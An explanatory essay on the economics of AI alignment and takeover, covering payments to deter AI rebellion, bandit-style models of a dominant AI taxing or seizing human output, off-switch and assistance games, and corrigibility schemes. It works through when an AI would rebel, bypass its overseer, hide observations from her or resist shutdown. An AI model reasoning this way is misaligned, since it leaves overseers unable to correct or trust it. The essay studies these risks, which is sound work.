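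These methods seem easier than teaching an AI to follow instructions, because developers can calculate which gamble it should choose. The hard part is getting the caution to carry over from small gambles to a real chance of taking over, which nobody can safely use for training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then asked it about astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time before training and around 70% of the time after training with the best methods. That is a large change, but an AI that chose to rebel even a few percent of the time would be very dangerous.

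Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models to act as if they were always reading a description of a cautious character. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best versions of two Qwen models made the suitably cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained on examples in the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. On two Gemma models, the example-based methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right amount of caution. Too much caution can make petty theft attractive, as in the earlier $10 example. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the trained preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation.

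Without such training, many leading models appear to be becoming less averse to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 valued this gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 at about 9.3, and by GPT-5.6 OpenAI's full-size model was risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The trend is probably not inevitable. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. But Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers about modest gambles may not predict what it would do with real power.

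Forethought also warns that a very cautious AI might disobey an instruction that slightly raised the risk of something it regarded as a catastrophe. If it cared only about human welfare, it might refuse to help with a project that would almost certainly do great good. Forethought therefore advises against giving this kind of caution to an AI whose goal is to maximize welfare without constraints.

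### Whether the deal would hold

People might not pay once they no longer need the AI's help. Davidson replies that payment would be cheap by then, that many of those who made the promise would still be alive, and that most people would think it right to keep it. Developers could set money aside early and build a track record by paying AIs that admit to being misaligned. Forethought adds that a charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. A good track record gives people a reason to keep paying while they want more deals, but it gives them less reason to make the last payment, which depends on law or conscience.

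Even if people mean to pay, the AI may not believe them, because developers control almost everything it sees and often test AIs with invented situations. Forethought recommends using a communication channel that never carries false offers, putting promises in public records that are hard to fake, and actually paying. The AI's doubts can also make a deal easier, since an apparent chance to escape might be a test too. To accept the deal, the AI only has to think that payment is more likely than a successful takeover. But if developers fake many chances to escape and also make fake offers, the AI will think both outcomes are less likely, and the deal may be no easier to make.

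Payment might also reward AIs for being dangerous. If people pay the square-root AI just enough to deter it, its pay rises from 40 to 90 when its chance of success rises from 20% to 30%, so it would gain by becoming more threatening or by seeming to. Davidson's suggestion that later compensation should make cooperation "comfortably in your interests" has this weakness, because a more dangerous AI would receive more. For admissions of misalignment, he would base the payment on what the information is worth to people, which seems better. A flat wage would also help. An AI with the bounded valuation would accept a sure 100 whenever its chance of success was below about 63%, so people wouldn't have to raise the wage each time it looked more dangerous.

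An AI that cooperates for payment will do so only as long as it expects more payments and can't do better without them. Forethought responds by proposing that people make deals with AIs before they are powerful enough to do better without payment, and use their help to align later ones. People would have to check whether the help was good, since a misaligned AI could hand over safety research that looked sound but left room for a takeover. Forethought suggests auditing some of the work closely, having another AI criticize it, or paying only once people can judge it.

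If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, waiting five years to pay raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633. At 50% a year, it would be nearly $3,000. After training for caution, all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models expressed a stronger preference for short-term reward. If the same thing happened in an AI's real choices, this training could make delayed payment expensive, even though it makes immediate payment cheap.

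### Why Becker's parent needs no contract

Becker's parent gives because she cares how her child is doing, so she has no final payment to avoid. As the vase example showed, she doesn't need a list of the child's duties either. People who only have a deal with an AI would rather pay it as little as it will accept, and the AI would rather do as little as the deal allows.

If people cared about the AI, their promises to it would be more credible but their threats less so. Suppose people control 1,000 units of resources, the AI controls none, and people want the AI to have a tenth. If the AI cooperates, it gets 100. If it rebels, it has a 20% chance of seizing everything. A failed rebellion destroys 200, and people who still care about the AI give it a tenth of the remaining 800.

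The square-root AI accepted a sure 100 when failure meant getting nothing. If people would instead give it 80 after a failed rebellion, its payoff is 10 from cooperating and 0.2 × √1,000 + 0.8 × √80, or about 13.5, from rebelling, so it rebels. To deter it, people would have to leave it with no more than about 21 if it failed, even though they would want to give it 80.

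## When an AI depends on human output and nobody is altruistic

An AI that people could neither reward nor punish might still limit what it takes from them for a selfish reason, since it can keep taking only while they keep producing. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models this idea. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. People don't care about the AI either, so the model has no equivalent of Becker's altruist. Thompson removes people's defenses one by one and works out whether the AI would still leave them anything.

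### When people can punish the AI or leave

At first, people can still punish the AI. It chooses whether to buy or steal the zinc, and they choose how to respond. Suppose a theft lowers their payoff by 15, while recovering the zinc and punishing the AI lowers it by only 10. They will respond, so an AI that foresees this buys the zinc. If responding lowered their payoff by 20, they would do better not to respond, and the AI would steal.

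Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because catching everyone would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing small amounts. Ten thefts that each cause people a loss of 1.5 do as much harm as one that causes a loss of 15, but no single small theft is worth spending 10 to punish. People would have to punish the pattern of thefts instead of each one. Becker's parent doesn't have this problem, because she saves money by cutting a gift.

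Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their production to a rival's territory, and they will do so permanently if the local AI ever takes everything. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc, which Thompson calls skimming. How much it can skim depends on how good the alternative is. If the rival would take 20 a year and people would lose the equivalent of 15 a year by moving, the local AI can take almost 35 before they leave. Thompson assumes the rival takes less than a local AI that steals everything, perhaps because it needs less zinc. If the AIs agreed to take equally large amounts, people would gain nothing by moving.

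### Why a thief might settle for a tax

One AI may also dominate all the others, leaving people with no alternative to it. The argument that they would still keep some of their output comes from a theory about warlords.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to the roving bandits he suppressed. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on. A bandit who settles and keeps other thieves out does better by taking a fixed part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to produce more. Olson called the settled bandit's stake in their future output an *encompassing interest*, and compared the bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, showed how such a stake limits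 an autocrat's theft and leads him to pay for public goods.

Thompson applies this to the dominant AI. Suppose the AI gains S by seizing everything this year, and s in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to produce. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every year. Its patience, δ, is the value between 0 and 1 that it puts today on a unit it will receive next year.

Taxing forever is worth

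T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and seizing everything is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 2/3. If it seizes everything, it gains an extra 60 this year and loses 30 in every later year. At a δ of 2/3, those later losses are worth exactly 60 today. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values taxing at 400 and seizing at 190, while one with a δ of 0.5 values them at 80 and 110. The same condition determines when an AI with rivals will skim, if s stands for what it can still take after people have moved.

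Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But it could still lose power, and Olson's rulers turn back into roving bandits when they don't expect to last. Suppose an AI values a unit next year at 0.95 of a unit today, but sees a 30% chance each year that a newer AI will displace it. A unit of next year's taxes is then worth 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, of a unit today. That is just below the threshold, so the AI seizes everything now. Rapid progress in AI could therefore make a dominant AI more destructive, and so could people's attempts to regain control. Training an AI to care only about the near future, perhaps as a precaution, would also weaken its reason not to seize everything.

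A larger prize raises the threshold too. If the AI could seize 1,000 instead of 100, it would need a δ of about 0.97.

Thompson suggests that the AI might even limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax, so that people would invest more and it could collect more. Olson doubted such promises because an autocrat can overrule any judge who might enforce them. His subjects therefore never fully believe him, and they invest less than they would if their property were safe.

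### When the AI has only one chance

In Thompson's last case, adapted from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa, people first choose how much to produce, and the AI then has a single opportunity to take from them. With no stake in the future, the AI seems certain to take everything, but people can leave it less to take by producing less.

People produce only enough to live on, because the AI would steal any surplus. With almost nothing to steal, the AI can either ignore them and use its time elsewhere or pay them in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose the zinc is worth 40 to the AI after the payment, and ignoring people is worth 30. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI pays only if it values a unit then at least 30/40 as much as a unit now. People keep their promise because the AI would seize what little they have if they took the money and made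 nothing.

Thompson writes that people's welfare falls with each successive case. In the model, however, a sufficiently patient AI pays them the full price in this case, as it did when they could punish theft. Even if the AI ignores them, they do better than people who pay a tax every year.

That result assumes that the AI, which can otherwise take whatever it likes, can't force people to work and doesn't take back its payment once they have delivered. Thompson discusses slavery separately, as a form of encompassing interest in which a patient owner keeps slaves healthy enough to be productive. Slavery might keep people alive, but they could no longer bargain by refusing to produce.

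### What the AI's restraint is worth to people

A tax is still a kind of theft, as Thompson says, and people would pay it every year. Olson's self-interested ruler raises the tax rate until raising it further would reduce revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 untaxed, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | People produce | AI takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
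| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The AI chooses 50%. Going from 40% to 50% gains it 1 and costs people 11, but it counts only the 1.

The AI would also do some useful things for people, though fewer than they would want. At a tax rate of 50%, it gets half of any increase in output. It would spend 10 on a road that raised output by 25, because it would get 12.5 back, but not on one that raised output by 15. In Olson's terms, a ruler spends on public goods until the last unit spent raises output by the reciprocal of his share, which is 2 units for a ruler who takes half and 3 for one who takes a third.

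The AI's payoff depends on what people produce, not on how they feel. If constant surveillance made people miserable but raised output by 2%, the AI would introduce it. It would not use any resources to cure a painful illness that didn't affect anyone's work. Sick and frightened people tend to work badly, so improving their welfare often raises output, but the AI has no reason to help them when doing so wouldn't raise output.

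People who don't produce have the least protection. The AI has a reason to feed children, who will work later. It has a reason to feed retired people only if workers would produce less when they expected to be abandoned in old age.

A stake in human output protects people only if the AI wants that output more than it wants other things. Tyler Cowen's *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximizing business, and names Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. A paperclip maximizer might fit the theory better than they did, because it would care about human beliefs and loyalties only if they affected its supply of zinc for paperclips. But an AI with strong views about how people should live might accept a poorer population in order to impose them.

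### Whether people stay worth taxing

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. A patient AI could still seize everything if it could use people's resources better than they can.

In the example, s was only 10 because people who had lost everything stopped producing much. But once the AI holds their land, energy and factories, it can run them itself, and s should include what it earns from them. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 40.

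| AI's yearly income after seizing everything | Patience (δ) needed for it to tax instead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 38 | 0.97 |
| 40 or more | No amount is enough |

Thompson's model assumes that s is smaller than T. The argument for this assumption is comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein also invoked. Even an AI that could make zinc faster than people might gain by leaving zinc production to them and using its computing power for work only it can do, such as designing nanomachines.

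In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the principle and illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia has to work 26 hours without trade and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Sylvania is slower at making both goods.

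Yudkowsky objects that the example takes the existence of Sylvania's workers for granted. The workers need land, food and energy, which may be worth more to others than their work is. Cars made it unprofitable to feed many horses, and European settlers could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading for what Native Americans produced on it.

He also argues against the hope that an AI with the whole solar system to use would leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 0.0000000454% of the Sun's light. An AI that left Earth this light would give up the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. But Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Giving up so little would be easy for an AI that cared even slightly about people, but an AI that didn't care would have no reason to do it.

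*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, states the missing assumption more precisely: in the standard theory, each side owns itself and can refuse to trade, so nobody ends up worse off than on their own. Horses couldn't refuse. If England conquered Portugal, the ruler of both would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on the ruler. An AI that can take what it wants is in the ruler's position. It may use comparative advantage to decide which work to give people, but the theory doesn't require it to pay them.

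Dealing with people may also take more effort than their work is worth. One commenter on the essay compares them to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Even if the adult's time is valuable, supervising the toddler would take more of it than cooking would.

Economic models suggest that people could keep their jobs and still have very little income to tax. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates an economy in which firms employ fourteen people, and then AIs as competent as the average person become available. All fourteen keep working, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. The economy is small and stylized, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

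*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In this model, each worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and labor's share of total income approaches zero. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's finding that average wages would still be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

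That condition matters because people also need food and somewhere to live. If data centers and robots compete for the same land and energy, the cost of keeping a person alive could rise while the price of replacing that person's work fell. Barnett (2025) warns of this outcome in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Such a person would have no surplus for Thompson's AI to tax. Olson noticed the same limit among hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own needs to make guarding him worthwhile.

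*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that some human work might stay valuable for longer, such as checking what AIs have done and deciding what they should aim for. That would help people in an economy that still serves human purposes. But an AI that cares only about paperclips already has its aim and has no use for people's opinions of the result.

### The intelligence curse

People could lose their economic value even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Governments and companies have often invested in people because people made them richer. If AI does the work instead, those who own or tax it lose much of this reason to invest in people. Some writers on AI call this the *intelligence curse*, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to neglect the rest of their economies and the people who work in them.

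Under Olson's rule for public goods, a government that cares only about its revenue pays for a public good only if its share of the added output exceeds the cost. Suppose the government takes a third of output. It will spend 10 on a school that raises output by 45, because it gets 15 back. If AI can do most of what the graduates would have done, the same school might raise output by only 15. The government would get back 5, so it wouldn't build the school, even though the children would have benefited from it.

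Resource-rich countries suggest that this is a strong tendency but not a rule. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocrats who took power in the 1970s. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Rulers who don't need taxes from their people may still spend money on them, out of concern or to prevent rebellion. An AI that could also replace soldiers and police would make rebellion less of a threat, so the comparison with oil may be too optimistic.

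People could also live on income from AI instead of wages. The hopeful argument in *AGI will not make labor worthless* relies partly on people owning the AIs and spending the gains on what other people make. This requires either widespread ownership or voters who can tax the owners. Either would be easier to achieve while the owners still need workers, because the owners would have less to gain by agreeing afterward. Neither would protect people from the AI in Thompson's model, which answers to no owner and pays no tax.

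## When the AI is the altruist and people are the ones helped

An AI whose payoff depends on human output has little reason to look after people who produce nothing. If its own goal were to help people, it would have a reason to look after them without needing a reward. In Becker's model of the household, this AI would be the altruistic parent and people would be the kids.

Becker takes the parent's altruism as given, but developers would have to create altruism in an AI without being able to write down exactly what people want. They would also want to be able to correct the AI if they got it wrong.

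### A machine that has to learn what people want

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share the person's payoff. At first only she knows what that payoff is, so the machine has to work it out from what she does. At each step both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for what she wants. The machine tries to maximize the total payoff it expects over time, given its current beliefs about θ.

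The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that such games could be the basis for controlling very capable AI. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind this approach: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

Russell starts from the problem that a machine that is sure of its goal can have a reason to stop people from switching it off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has such a reason even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. A robot that is unsure what people want can treat their reaching for the switch as a sign that it has misunderstood them.

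*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, can reward a system for fooling people because it rewards the answers they rate highly. In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing by fooling the person, because its payoff depends on what she really wants.

Until recently, researchers had solved these games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house. Only the player sees the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A standard learning algorithm failed because most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then split the job between a neural network, which predicts the plan and the player's next moves,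 and a search procedure, which uses those predictions to decide what to do.

With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. If a player knocked a block off a wall that was too high, the new assistant often removed the other excess blocks.

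In one experiment with the algorithm that failed, the researchers gave the assistant credit only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by keeping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. A fairly small departure from a shared payoff is enough to create a conflict. The researchers could avoid this conflict because they had the plan of the house and could score every block against it, but nobody has a plan like that for human welfare.

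### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a helpful machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

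Suppose the machine assigns a 70% chance that the action would benefit the person by 10 and a 30% chance that it would harm her by 15. She knows which it is. Acting without waiting for her decision is worth 7 − 4.5, or 2.5, on average. Waiting is worth 7 on average, because she allows the action only when it is good for her. A machine whose only goal is her welfare therefore does not disable the switch.

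The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min(G, L)

where G is the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good (here 7) and L is the expected harm from the cases in which it is bad (here 4.5). With a person who always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either way.

The machine waits because her decision carries information. If she pressed the switch at random, the machine would do better to decide for itself.

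Real people fall somewhere in between. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth G(1 − e) − Le. When the action looks good on balance, waiting is better than acting at once only if *e* is below L/(G + L).

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits, person never errs | Waits, person errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
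| 70% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14% |
| 98% | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 3% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0% |

A machine that is 70% confident will defer to a fairly unreliable overseer, but one that is 98% confident will bypass a person who is right 95% of the time. Sometimes a machine should bypass the person, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

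People most need the off switch when the machine has misunderstood what they want but is sure that it hasn't, which is also when it has the least reason to leave the switch alone. The machine also defers less as it learns, so good behaviour early on, while it is still unsure, is weak evidence of what it will do later.

The result also depends on the AI having no payoff of its own. Suppose it gives human welfare a weight of α and also gains *k* for itself if the action goes ahead. With the 70% belief and a person who never errs, acting at once is worth 2.5α + *k* and waiting is worth 7α + 0.7*k*. The AI waits only if α exceeds *k*/15. This is the same threshold as before, the AI's gain divided by the harm to people, so uncertainty about what people want doesn't lower it.

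### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine with exactly the right payoff may act without giving a perfectly rational person the chance to switch it off.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

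| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she can decide based only on her own version. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and the payoff is 0. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff across the two versions is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because running the older code on the wrong machine does little damage.

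Garber and colleagues show that the obvious remedies, giving the person more information or letting her exchange short messages with the assistant, sometimes backfire by making the assistant defer less. The problem disappears if one side can tell the other everything it has seen, because the better-informed side can then decide. But an AI that has read a million files can't pass on all that information in a form a person can use.

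An assistant may also gain by reducing what the person sees, which *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) calls observation interference. So an overseer who catches an AI bypassing her or hiding something can't conclude that its goals differ from hers, and an AI with different goals would have a plausible excuse for doing the same.

### Ranking deference above helpfulness

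One response is to make the AI defer whatever it believes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that can't be undone.
5. Do the task well.

The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning that the AI accepts correction. It shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent or provoke its own shutdown, builds only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi proves that an ordinary reward can't guarantee all of this in every environment where the AI could tamper with its reward or where the reward gives a disaster a positive score.

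The ranking works through weights. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10. In a simple case, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 would satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The first objective scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so the AI loses 2 × 43 = 86 points by acting. The most it could gain in return is 44 from truthfulness, 21 from caution and 20 from the task, for a total of 85, so it waits. The five scores still add up to a single number, so the safety comes from what Nayebi puts into that number and from the limit on the task score. If the task score were unlimited, no fixed weights would be enough, just as no fixed α was enough for an AI with unlimited gains.

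This AI waits even when it is certain and the person is unreliable. If it is 98% confident that its action will help her and she errs 5% of the time, waiting lowers the action's expected value by only about 0.2. If she is a toddler pressing buttons at random, waiting halves that value, from 9.5 to 4.75. Nayebi also shows that being corrigible and being beneficial are separate properties. An obedient AI helps people on balance only if they reliably stop it when it is about to do harm.

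Developers would have to train an AI to have these objectives, and training is imperfect. In the one-round game, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in what the AI learned and how it plans. For longer tasks, Nayebi's guarantee assumes that each safety margin is larger than anything later rounds could add to the AI's payoff. The margin for caution is smaller than the weight on caution, while later rounds could change the payoff by more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, where γ is the value of the next round relative to this one. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below one-ninth. The proof covers only an AI that gives later rounds very little weight, so it doesn't apply to one running a month-long project.

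Nayebi lists other limits. Current tests of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but agents that use tools for hours would need better tests. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, although checking its behaviour over a limited period is feasible.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

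Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, doubts that people can stay in control of AI. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he criticized companies for trying to keep AI submissive. He predicted that this won't work because AIs will be much smarter than people and will find ways around it (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). Hinton expects any capable agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

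Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his summary: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

An AI that can rewrite its own code could remove its concern for people. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to stop being bothered by crying because that would be bad for the baby. He thinks only other advanced AIs could restrain an AI "mother" that did turn dangerous.

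Hinton repeated the proposal several times in 2026, but he doesn't think the problem is solved. In October he told an audience in Tenerife that developers should build lasting concern for people into AI. He also questioned whether that concern would endure in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. A month earlier, in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not human well-being.

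Some objections are to the maternal metaphor. Harrison Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists, and a column on TechCentral.ie calls the idea sexist. Neither objection bears much on whether developers could build an AI that cares. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the more substantial objection that the proposal neglects people's dignity and agency, which TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity* also covers. The metaphor puts people in the position of a baby, who doesn't decide how the household runs.

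The off-switch game makes this worry more precise. A mother is in the position of the car with the toddler. She is confident in her judgment and the child's is unreliable, so she overrules him for his own good. An AI with maternal instincts would probably overrule people who tried to switch it off, so developers would have to get its idea of human welfare nearly right the first time. Hinton would presumably reply that people will lose the off switch anyway. If so, an AI that cares about people is clearly better than one that doesn't. But if people could have kept the off switch, developers who relied on maternal instincts would have needlessly given up a useful safeguard.

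The strength of the instinct also matters. Hinton has said that AI must care about people more than about itself. In the terms used earlier, this means a weight α above 1, which stops plain theft but doesn't stop an AI from doing 15 units of harm for a gain of 1,000. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a stricter reading of the requirement, in which crossing the boundary that care sets must never be worthwhile, however valuable the machine's own goals become. This is a ranking like Nayebi's, but with care for people at the top instead of deference.

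### How selfish people would treat a caring AI

Suppose developers build an AI that cares about people, and it controls a lot of resources. If the conditions of the rotten kid theorem hold, even selfish people won't enrich themselves in ways that cause their neighbours larger losses, and the AI won't have to police anyone.

The same AI could also discourage people from doing things for themselves, as in the Samaritan's dilemma. Suppose learning a skill takes a woman 20 in effort and brings her a benefit of 30. Without help, she learns it and comes out 10 ahead. If she expects an AI to provide 24 of that benefit later even if she doesn't learn the skill, learning it adds only 6, which is less than the effort it takes, so she doesn't learn it.

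Whether this is a loss depends on how much the AI's help takes from other people. If providing the 24 takes 24 from them, her decision wastes the 10 she would have gained by learning. If it takes only 1, relying on the AI leaves everyone together 23 better off, which is more than the 10 from learning. Few people, for instance, regret being unable to do long division quickly. But she might need the skill when the AI isn't available, or other people might depend on her having it. If learning would also have let her catch AI mistakes that would leave others 20 worse off, it would have been worth 30 in total, but she has no reason to count the 20 that goes to others.

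*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) treats this danger as a failure of care. It draws on the writer Brian Christian, who sees alignment research as moving towards a caregiving relationship as it shifts from hand-coding behaviour to having AI learn from people's demonstrations and judgments. Christian suggests that a powerful AI could spoil people and make them passive.

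### Does help from AI erode skill?

There is some evidence that an AI's help can leave people less able to work without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics problems with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes, and then took an exam without any aids. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and did little or no harm on the exam.

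In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code.

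Experts may lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done *without* AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

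The two experiments measured learning over hours or weeks, and neither shows that people chose to learn less because they expected to be rescued. They may have learned less because they had less practice. For designing a caring AI, the most useful finding is how much the kind of help mattered. Students given hints gained more from their practice than students given answers, and kept what they would otherwise have lost.

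### When several people share one helper

An AI that serves many people has to weigh their wishes against each other, which gives each person a reason to misstate their own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that learns what several people want by observing what they do, and tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs.

Here is a small case. An AI will carry out one of three projects for Ann and Ben.

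| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's true payoff | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben's true payoff | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Total if Ann claims 10, 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If both people are honest, an AI that believes them picks B. If Ann exaggerates, it picks A, which gives her 6 instead of 4 but reduces their combined payoff from 9 to 6. The AI's altruism doesn't prevent this, because Ann is exploiting its aim of doing the most good.

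No rule for combining reports fully solves this. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where people's demonstrations matter little to them compared with what the machine does later. In those cases, only two kinds of deterministic rule give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do. One limits the machine to two possible outcomes, and the other lets one person choose the outcome.

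Charging people for the effect of their reports can discourage lying. If Ann had to pay Ben the 5 he loses when her claim changes the decision, lying would leave her with 1 instead of 4. But this needs a currency that people value in the same way, and poor people might be unable to pay.

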